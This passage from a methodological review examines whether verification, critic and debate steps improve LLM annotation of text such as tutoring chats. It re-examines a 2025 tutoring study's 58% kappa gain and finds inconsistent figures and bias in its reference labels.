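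They did find exceptions, where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Annotation may share some of this advantage, because a verifier can check a label against each exclusion in the codebook. But the first prompt can contain the same exclusions, so the improved prompt is still the right baseline.

Later results are more mixed. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has models write their reasoning as separate steps, which makes errors easier to locate. Self-correction then fixed more answers than it spoiled, but over repeated rounds the models became worse at recognising correct answers.

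A separate check may also help newer models less because they already check themselves while answering. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Counting the compute used for verification can reverse a result. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had models solve mathematics problems many times, then chose an answer either by majority vote or by having a model score each solution. Scoring looked four times as efficient as voting when they counted only solutions. Once they included the 32 verifications each solution had received, scoring needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. Verification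 was more useful on hard problems, and it beat voting at very large compute budgets.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies of systems in which several LLMs interact. Five had compared the same systems with both a single pass and a vote or similar sampled baseline. The system beat the single pass in 123 results, but 53 of those leads disappeared against the stronger baseline. Most of the 53 had already been within sampling noise, so some disappeared because the results were weak and others because the comparison with a single pass was unfair. The selection also leans towards sceptical work, as six of the nine studies were critical audits.

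In one of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single run and 71.5% after a debate among five agents, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote among the five agents' answers before any debate scored 74.7%, so the debate lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The vote also took less computation, because it used only the first part of the debate's output.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also had five copies of a small model debate exam questions. They got 56.7% right, compared with 58.1% for the best result from voting, which used fewer tokens. In a placebo version, where the messages from other agents concerned different questions, accuracy was still 55.0%, so the content of the debate contributed little on these 250 questions. A team testing a verifier could run a similar control by giving it reasons that the annotator had written for another message.

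Other recent comparisons gave mostly similar results. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team of agents scored 0.015 higher than a single agent with the same number of calls, a difference well within noise, and only tied with it when the team had two to three times the compute. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did at least as well as multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked steps when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens.

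However, extra structure can be worthwhile when it directs effort to the checks that most need repeating. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), LLMs check artificial web tasks for defects. A procedure that repeated only the checks most likely to be affected by an earlier repair raised the share of workable tasks from 70.4% to 87.4%, with nearly the same number of tokens as a single verifier.

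None of these experiments involved applying a codebook. A vote may help less in annotation, because a model that misreads a category will often misread it on every pass. An annotation study therefore needs to measure the equal-call vote as a baseline and can't assume it will win.

### Group discussion in annotation

Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, tested discussion on an annotation task close to the running example. They used 579 segments of online mathematics tutoring and eight yes-or-no codes. Two copies of a model discussed their labels, sometimes with different assigned personalities, and a third copy decided if they could not agree. The team compared 77,273 decisions with human labels, using six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters:

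| Model | Single agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| WizardLM 2, 7 billion | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| OpenHermes V2, 7 billion | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 85.5% | 81.6% |

They then made 432 comparisons by model, code, temperature and personality. Of the 70 significant differences, the single agent did better in 65. The group did better in the other five, all with the model OpenHermes on the code "guiding feedback". The single agent also used less compute, so this comparison gives no reason to add the discussion.

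However, these figures are raw agreement, and most of the codes are rare. Borchers and colleagues report base rates that average about 7.6%, so a rule that never applied any code would match about 92% of the human labels, which is higher than any entry in the table. A group that applied codes more readily could lose raw agreement while finding more real cases. A kappa for each code would make the comparison more informative. The comparison also used small models and a codebook that people had already refined, which left less for a discussion to resolve.

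### A critic that reviews only positive labels

Dunivin and colleagues had more success with a critic on the Apache emails. Many of GPT-4o's positive labels were wrong, so they wrote a second prompt for the same model. It described the two main types of error and asked the model to confirm or reject each positive label on the four codes with the most errors. Only about 15% of the original labels were positive, so the model had relatively few to review.

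The effect on the 60 re-read emails for each code can be reconstructed from their published rates:

| Code | Correct labels before review | Correct labels after review | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors' involvement | 28 of 60 (47%) | 21 of 26 (81%) | 7 |
| Technical and market value | 32 of 60 (53%) | 30 of 37 (81%) | 2 |
| Fit with Apache's culture | 44 of 60 (73%) | 41 of 45 (91%) | 3 |
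| Compliance with policy | 48 of 60 (80%) | 48 of 53 (91%) | 0 |

This is a substantial improvement for someone who wants to read or quote the labelled emails. But the error types in the critic's prompt came from these same emails, so the critic may do less well on new ones.

For the full collection, the team reports F1 gains of 0.04 to 0.25 on these codes. Kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.78 for mentors' involvement and from 0.50 to 0.68 for technical and market value. These two gains, the largest, are probably too high. A critic that only removes labels can't find new cases, yet the published figures imply that correct mentor labels rose from about 2.4% to 2.9% of emails.

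The inconsistency seems to come from combining two samples. In the random sample of 150 emails, the critic removed two of seven mentor labels, while in the larger set of re-read emails it removed 34 of 60. If the rates from the re-read emails apply throughout, F1 for mentors' involvement rises by 0.14 at most, and by only about 0.04 at the prevalence the team estimated.

The baseline also favours the critic, because only the critic's prompt included a stricter rule that Dunivin and colleagues adopted while examining the errors. Under this rule, which they also applied to the new reference labels, an email counts only if it uses a criterion to judge a project, not if it merely debates the criterion. Some of the gain may therefore come from telling the model the rule, as in the writing task that Huang and colleagues re-examined. A first pass with the same rule in its prompt would have separated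 the effect of the rule from that of the critic.

### Absolute and relative gains

The same results can look large or small depending on how a report states them:

| κ before | κ after | Δκ | Relative gain | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 25% | 38% |

The relative gain is Δκ divided by the baseline kappa, and the share of the gap closed is Δκ divided by one minus the baseline kappa. A given Δκ looks larger as a relative gain when the baseline is low, and larger as a share of the gap when the baseline is high. If chance agreement stays the same, the share of the gap closed equals the share of mismatches removed. In the tutoring example, chance agreement rose, so the check removed 20% of the mismatches but closed only 17% of the gap.

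Relative gains are misleading when the starting kappa is near zero. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is a gain of 400%. A percentage change from a negative kappa makes no sense.

Averaging relative changes causes another problem. In the tutoring example, the changes are +9% for explanation, +4% for praise and −31% for probing questions, which average −6%. Yet the unweighted mean kappa rose by about 1%. A researcher could honestly report either figure as the average improvement. Reporting both kappas and Δκ for every category avoids this ambiguity and lets readers calculate any percentage they want.

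### Why low baselines show large gains

Categories with the lowest baseline kappas often seem to improve most, even if the added step does nothing. Suppose 20 categories all have a true kappa of 0.50, and small samples produce random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the 20 measured kappas will be about 0.31 on average. If the team measures that category again on new messages, it should expect about 0.50, an apparent gain of 60%. The category with the highest kappa will seem to get worse, falling from about 0.69 to 0.50. This is regression to the mean, which happens because extreme values are partly due to luck that is unlikely to repeat.

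Using the same messages and reference labels for both pipelines removes much of this effect, because both kappas then share most of the sampling error, though not the random variation between LLM runs. A simple check is to run the unchanged first pass twice and calculate the "gain" of the second run for each category. If the weak categories also improve in this check, their improvement shouldn't be attributed to the added step. A team that wants to fix only its weakest categories should pick them on one sample and measure the gain on another.

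Low baselines can also show larger gains for a real reason, since they leave a checker more errors to fix and fewer correct labels to spoil. Suppose a checker fixes a share *f* of the wrong labels and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. If the first pass has accuracy *a*, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

With *f* = 30% and *s* = 10%, the added step raises an annotator's accuracy from 50% to 60%, leaves it unchanged at 75%, and lowers it from 90% to 84%. The break-even accuracy is *f* / (*f* + *s*). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same threshold for debates between models.

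*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) found in experiments that accuracy under repeated self-correction converged to the same final value whatever the starting accuracy. A gain measured with a weak annotator is therefore poor evidence of how the same check would affect a strong one.

### Testing Δκ with paired data

In the tutoring example, the 95% interval for overall kappa is 0.65–0.74 before checking and 0.71–0.78 after. Both kappas come from the same 1,000 messages, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the gain could be due to chance. If a sample happens to contain many easy messages, both kappas rise, and the difference between them changes less than either kappa does.

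How much less depends on how many labels the checker changed, which the two agreement tables don't show. They show a net gain of 32 matches. The checker might have fixed 45 labels and spoiled 13, or fixed 97 and spoiled 65, and the two tables would be the same in both cases. The uncertainty would not:

| What the checker did | 95% interval for Δκ |
|---|---|
| Fixed 45 labels and spoiled 13 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
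| Fixed 97 labels and spoiled 65 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| Unknown, with the tables treated as separate samples | −0.01 to 0.11 |

The team therefore needs to save three labels for every message: the reference label, the baseline's label and the label after checking. A paired bootstrap works like the bootstrap for one kappa, except that each draw keeps a message's three labels together. The program calculates both kappas from each draw and subtracts one from the other. These differences give the interval for Δκ.

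The same procedure gives an interval for each category. For probing questions, Δκ is −0.07, and even if the checker changed as few labels as possible, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.01. This interval includes zero, so a thousand messages are not quite enough to show that kappa fell for this category. The evidence that the checker discards real probing questions is much stronger, since with that minimum number of changes it removed 13 correct labels and added none.

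A paired bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from the sampling of messages but treats the saved labels as fixed. If either pipeline gives different labels when run again, the team should run both several times and report how much Δκ varies between runs.

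## A tutoring study re-examined

Bakhtawar Ahtisham and five colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, posted *AI Annotation Orchestration* in November 2025 for the 2026 conference on Learning Analytics and Knowledge. Liu and colleagues already cite its 58% gain over unverified labels in their review of earlier work, without giving the kappas behind it. The original paper's figures are detailed enough to show how the 58% arose, but some of them contradict each other.

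### Design

The team took 1,881 utterances from 30 randomly sampled maths sessions on an online tutoring service, which they call MegaTutor to hide its name. Its volunteers help secondary-school students by text chat, with a shared whiteboard. The codebook has eleven tutor moves, and each tutor utterance gets the one that fits best. The moves include praise, error correction and giving a hint. Some are similar to each other. "Prompting" is asking a question that moves the problem forward ("What's your next step?"), "probing student thinking" is asking the student to justify a step, and "revoicing" is restating the student's idea.

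GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude model did the labelling. The paper calls the Claude model "Claude Sonnet Opus 4", which combines the names of two Anthropic products, so it isn't clear which one the team used. In the unverified set-up, a model labelled each utterance once and added a short reason. Its input was the utterance, the student's turn before it and the tutor's previous turn. In the other set-ups, a verifier then checked the label against the codebook and either kept or revised it. A cross-verifier also received the annotator's reason. There were three self-verified set-ups and six cross-verified ones, because GPT(Claude) and Claude(GPT) count separately.

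Ahtisham's team report kappa for each move because an overall mean can hide differences between moves. They measure Δκ from the annotator's own first pass to isolate the effect of verification, so the baseline for GPT(Gemini) is Gemini alone. Both choices are sound, but the second is useful for deciding whether to have GPT check labels Gemini has already produced, not for deciding which pipeline to build when there are no labels yet.

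### Results

On the first pass, kappa was above 0.60 for praise and emotional support, between 0.30 and 0.50 for error correction and explanation, and often below 0.20 for prompting, revoicing and probing. The team attributes this to the moves with low kappa depending on what the tutor intended. "What next?" might be prompting, probing or scaffolding (breaking a task into ordered steps), depending on the turns before it. Claude did slightly better on the emotional moves, Gemini on probing, and GPT on explanation and error correction.

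Self-verification raised kappa for nearly every move, with median gains of 0.20 to 0.30. The moves with the lowest initial kappa gained the most, a pattern that both a useful check and, to some extent, regression to the mean would produce. Cross-verification helped in some pairings and hurt in others. Even after verification, prompting and revoicing reached only slight to moderate agreement.

The kappas for single moves appear only as bars and points in charts, and the paper doesn't say how many utterances belong to each move. The averages over all moves and models are in the text. The last two columns here are calculated from them:

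| Set-up | Mean κ | Δκ | Relative gain | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (3) | 0.32 | – | – | – |
| Self-verified (3) | 0.64 | +0.32 | 100% | 47% |
| Cross-verified (6) | 0.44 | +0.12 | 38% | 18% |
| All verified (9) | 0.51 | +0.19 | 58% | 27% |

The 58% is the relative gain from 0.32 to 0.51, and 0.51 is the average of nine set-ups:

(3 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.44) / 9 = 0.507

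The gain therefore depends on how many set-ups of each kind the team ran, even if every label stays the same. With the same two means, it would be 69% if each annotator had one cross-verified set-up instead of two. It would be 44% with ten models, which would give ten self-verified set-ups and 90 cross-verified ones.

A researcher would use one of the nine pipelines, not their average. On these figures, self-verification added 0.32 to kappa and cross-verification added 0.12. The average gain of 0.19 is a 58% increase, but it would be a 32% increase if the first pass had a kappa of 0.60.

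### Figures that don't fit together

According to the paper, all three models averaged above 0.60 after self-verification, with Gemini at 0.77 and GPT at 0.73. The mean of the three must then be above (0.77 + 0.73 + 0.60) / 3, or 0.70, but the paper gives it as 0.64. A mean of 0.64 would require Claude to average 0.42, well below the stated minimum. If the figures for the individual models are right, self-verification gained at least 0.38 and the headline gain should be at least 65%. The error could therefore have made the published gain either too small or too large.

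Gemini's 0.77 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that prompting and revoicing stayed at slight to moderate levels. If Gemini reached 0.60 on both, the top of the "moderate" range, its other nine moves would have to average 0.81. That is possible, but only if few of those nine had the middling agreement that the paper describes.

The account of Claude checking GPT changes from one passage to another. The pairing is first described as lowering kappa on several moves, perhaps because Claude was too strict. A page later, it is one of two pairings that "consistently improve agreement" on moves such as prompting and probing. The discussion then cites it as a pairing that occasionally does harm. All three statements could be true if Claude helped on some moves and hurt on others, but the wording would still be odd.

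A simpler explanation is that the team wrote Claude(GPT) when they meant Gemini(GPT). In the second passage, they praise Claude(GPT) and Gemini(Claude), then say that reversing the order, as in Claude(Gemini) or GPT(Gemini), often gives worse results. But GPT(Gemini) is the reverse of Gemini(GPT), which they never mention there. Replacing Claude(GPT) with Gemini(GPT) makes the reversals match and removes the contradiction. This is a guess, and only the kappas for each pairing could confirm it. If it is right, Gemini was the verifier in both of the praised pairings, which matters because Gemini had helped to make the reference labels.

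### How the team made the reference labels

One author labelled all 30 transcripts by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same transcripts from a prompt with the definition of each move and some examples. The two disagreed on 501 utterances, or 26.6%. For these, a reviewer with experience of tutoring saw both labels, in random order and without their sources, and chose one. The reviewer sided with Gemini 53.23% of the time. (No whole number out of 501 gives exactly this percentage, so a few cases may have gone missing. The paper also calls the reviewer external in one sentence and "Author 3" in another.)

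Hiding the sources kept the reviewer from favouring the person or the machine. But this procedure can't correct an utterance on which the human and Gemini made the same mistake, or one on which they made different mistakes, because the reviewer had to choose one of their labels. With only one reviewer, we don't know how often a second would have chosen differently. With 501 cases, 53% is within sampling error of 50%, which would be expected if the reviewer chose at random, or if the reviewer was careful and the two annotators were equally good.

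The paper stops there, but its counts also show how close each annotator was to the final reference:

| Utterances | Number | Whose label became the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Human and Gemini agreed | 1,380 | Both |
| Reviewer chose Gemini | about 267 | Gemini's |
| Reviewer chose the human | about 234 | The human's |

The Gemini pass matches the reference on about 1,647 of 1,881 utterances (88%), and the human coder matches it on about 86%. Labels drafted by a model inflate that model's score, as an earlier section explained, and Gemini supplied one of the two candidate labels for every utterance here.

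The 73.4% on which the human and Gemini agreed before any review has no such inflation, as long as the human worked without seeing Gemini's labels. The paper doesn't give the chance agreement needed to turn either percentage into a kappa. For three plausible values, overall kappa would be:

| Chance agreement | Gemini and the human coder | Gemini and the final reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
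| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

In this pass, the same Gemini model annotated the same transcripts once, without verification and apparently with much the same prompt. Yet the unverified set-ups in the experiment average 0.32, and the team reports that Gemini was not much better than the other two models.

### Why is the baseline so low?

The paper doesn't mention this gap, and its figures aren't enough to identify the cause. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be correct.

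**The kind of average.** The 0.32 is an unweighted mean over eleven moves, whereas the kappas in the last table are overall values, in which rare moves hardly count. Three common moves at 0.85 and eight rare ones averaging 0.12 would give an unweighted mean of 0.32 and a high overall kappa. This must explain some of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it. When two annotators use a label equally often, for a share *q* of *N* items, the number of items on which only one of them uses it is

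(1 − κ) × 2*q*(1 − *q*) × *N*

If prompting made up 10% of the utterances and Gemini's kappa for it was 0.20, about 271 mismatches (0.8 × 0.18 × 1,881) would involve prompting. The first Gemini pass had only about 234 mismatches with the reference in all. To stay within that total, prompting would have to make up less than about 9% of utterances even if Gemini had made no other kind of error, and the paper also reports weak results for revoicing, probing, explanation and error correction. The two Gemini passes must therefore have produced quite different labels, unless nearly all of the chat consists of the few moves that the models labelled well.

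In the experiment, a model received two earlier turns with each utterance. The reference pass is described only as Gemini processing the transcripts, so Gemini may have read longer stretches of conversation. If it did, it had a better chance of telling prompting from probing, and giving a first pass more context might improve the annotations as much as adding a verification step.

Random variation between runs is unlikely, on its own, to explain the difference between a kappa of about 0.8 and one near 0.3. Liu and colleagues ran four models twice over educators' messages with identical settings and found kappas of 0.87 to 0.995 between the runs. They used a different codebook and kept randomness to a minimum, so the tutoring models may have varied more, but they would have had to vary far more to produce that difference.

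**Lost or misplaced labels.** The team split the transcripts into chunks of about 80 turns, with an overlap of one or two turns. If a model skips a turn in a long batch, every later label in that chunk can end up on the wrong utterance, though there is no direct evidence that this happened in the tutoring study. Members of the same group built an annotation tool partly to catch faults of this general sort. The tool, described in *Sandpiper* (Hedley, Pietrzak and colleagues, 2026), checks each reply for the required format and asks the model again if the reply fails. A verifier that looks at each utterance with its label would easily repair misplaced labels and raise kappa sharply, but a script that counts rows would cost less.

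The study's 1,881 utterances average 63 per session. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,654 maths sessions from a similar American service, which average 34 utterances from tutors and 59 from tutors and students together. The 1,881 may therefore include students' turns, which get no tutor move and on which the human and Gemini would agree automatically. If 57% of the utterances came from tutors, as in the *MTM* sessions, Gemini's match with the reference on tutors' utterances would fall from 88% to about 78%, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

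The quickest way to find out is to compare Gemini's two sets of labels, which needs no new data. If they differ widely, the next step is to find what changed between the two passes. If self-verification mostly brought the labels back to where the first Gemini pass had been, then its gain came from repairing a poor baseline, and a researcher with a good first pass shouldn't expect the same gain.

### The team's reply on bias

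Ahtisham's team acknowledge that their reference could favour LLMs. They say they have no evidence of such a bias, because Gemini, which helped make the reference, did not substantially outperform the other models as an annotator.

That reply considers only the unverified passes, and Gemini had the highest mean of the three models after self-verification. Even a tie on the unverified passes doesn't rule out a bias, because Gemini might have come last without it. The tie is also strange. Gemini's earlier labels matched the reference on 88% of utterances, so it should have had a large advantage when it labeled the same utterances again. It had none, so its new labels must have differed greatly from the earlier ones. The bias may therefore have helped Gemini's unverified pass very little, but such a large difference between its two sets of labels also casts doubt on that pass as a baseline.

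The team could run a better test by scoring every set-up against the human coder's original labels, which it already has and which Gemini did not influence. Any verification gain that remained could not be due to Gemini's part in the reference. The team could also report the gain separately for the 1,380 agreed utterances and the 501 disputed ones.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), another study of maths tutoring, reports a cleaner procedure on a smaller scale. Its human annotators began with a kappa of 0.588, then settled their 29 disputed items without access to the LLM's classifications. This took about 90 minutes, or three minutes per item. At that pace, settling 501 disputes would take 26 hours, and a second person would also need time to label all 1,881 utterances. That workload is presumably why teams use a model as the second coder.

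### Missing comparisons

The study includes only one of the baselines from the previous section, the annotator's first pass. The most important omission is a second independent pass by the same model or, better, a vote among three. The omission matters here because an independent pass by Gemini exists and appears to be far better than the baseline.

The paper doesn't compare each cross-verified pair with the verifier working alone, but its averages allow an overall comparison. Each model is the verifier in two of the six pairs and the annotator in two, so the verifiers' own first passes also average 0.32. The pairs average 0.12 higher, though the difference for an individual pair could be quite different.

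Self-verification and cross-verification both take two calls per utterance, so they can be compared at roughly equal compute. Self-verification is ahead by 0.20, which is surprising because Lu and colleagues found the opposite tendency on mathematics and other problems with definite answers. The design doesn't easily explain the gap either, since the same three models did all the checking with the same codebook, and the first drafts were equally good on average. Perhaps the models revised their own labels more freely than those of other models. The team logged every decision to keep or revise a label, but the paper doesn't report the totals.

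The paper also gives no confidence intervals. For a move that makes up 2% of the utterances (38 of them) and has a kappa of 0.20, the large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.07 to 0.33, and a bootstrap over the 30 sessions would probably give a wider one. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.32 averaged over eleven moves and three models, but it could well explain the differences between single pairings on single moves, which the paper interprets as strictness or sensitivity to context.

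The study also has no kappa between two people. The nearest substitute is in later work by the same group, *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), in which two veteran teachers applied a new codebook to tutoring sessions. Their kappa was 0.65 in the first round and 0.78 after clarifications. Gemini's self-verified mean of 0.77 would put it about level with them, which is either a remarkable result or a further sign that the reference suits Gemini. The new codebook also changes the category boundaries that gave the models trouble. "Probing" now covers categorical or yes–no questions, such as "Are you with me?", while a request to explain one's reasoning counts as a kind of "prompting". If experts found these boundaries worth changing, some of the low kappas probably came from the old definitions.

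On these transcripts, asking a model to check its labels against the codebook brought them much closer to the reference than the recorded first pass for all three models. Asking a different model to check was less dependable. With or without a check, praise and emotional support were easier to label than prompting and revoicing. A team with a weak first pass has good reason to try self-verification on its own data, but no reason to expect 58% or to prefer checking over a better prompt or more context.

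### Later work

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on the original 1,881 utterances. The closest outside comparison is Borchers and colleagues' test of group discussion, which also covers maths tutoring and uses human labels, but its agents debated their labels rather than checking them one at a time.

Three of the original authors have run a similar experiment on better reference labels. Ahtisham, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2026), in *Optimizing LLM Annotation of Classroom Discourse through Multi-Agent Orchestration*, used 800 teachers' utterances from TalkMoves, a public collection of maths lessons that expert educators had labelled with a kappa above 0.90. They tested three standard models and three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. After a first pass and a self-check, a further model read the checked labels and made a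 final decision. They report F1, which is close to kappa when a category is rare. Averaged over the three models of each type, the results for the self-check are:

| Teacher's move | Standard models: first pass | Standard models: self-checked | Reasoning models: first pass | Reasoning models: self-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone together | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Revoicing | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
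| Pressing for reasoning | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Relating to another's idea | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pressing for accuracy | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| None of these | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Restating | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With standard models, the self-check adds 0.08, a quarter of the gain in the first study. With reasoning models it adds 0.02, and about three quarters of that comes from a single category, "keeping everyone together". The improvement on each of the other six is 0.01 or less, too small to distinguish from zero with 800 utterances. A reasoning model's first-pass labels are also almost as reliable as a standard model's checked labels. These results fit the suspicion that much of the earlier gain came from a weak baseline, but they don't refute the earlier result, because the two studies differ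 in their data, models and measure.

These figures need some caution too, because the paper's text does not match its table of results. In the text, the score for revoicing rises from about 0.30 to 0.44–0.46 with verification and to 0.52–0.54 after the final decision. In the table, no model scores above 0.35 on revoicing at any stage. The text also gives an average F1 of about 0.60 after the final decision, but the table's values average 0.53 to 0.54. The experiment again has no second independent pass and no vote.

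The group has since tried to find out which labels need checking. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) collected 30,300 labels for TalkMoves lessons, each with the model's stated reason, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the reason alone whether the label was correct. It reached an F1 of 0.83. Reasons for wrong labels were about five times as likely to use hedges such as "might" or "could" as reasons for correct ones. A team could use such a classifier to send only the doubtful labels to a verifier, which would also protect correct labels from needless revision. The paper doesn't test using the classifier with a verifier.

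The first study links to an appendix with its prompt materials, but the paper mentions no release of the 1,881 utterances or their labels. Kizilcec and colleagues describe 4,654 sessions of text transcripts, and their paper mentions no labels for tutor moves. An outsider could therefore repeat the procedure on similar chats but could not recompute the original kappas. The original researchers could do so fairly easily, because Hedley and colleagues' tool already calculates kappa, precision and recall across different runs, models and human labels, and a second unverified pass would be one more run.
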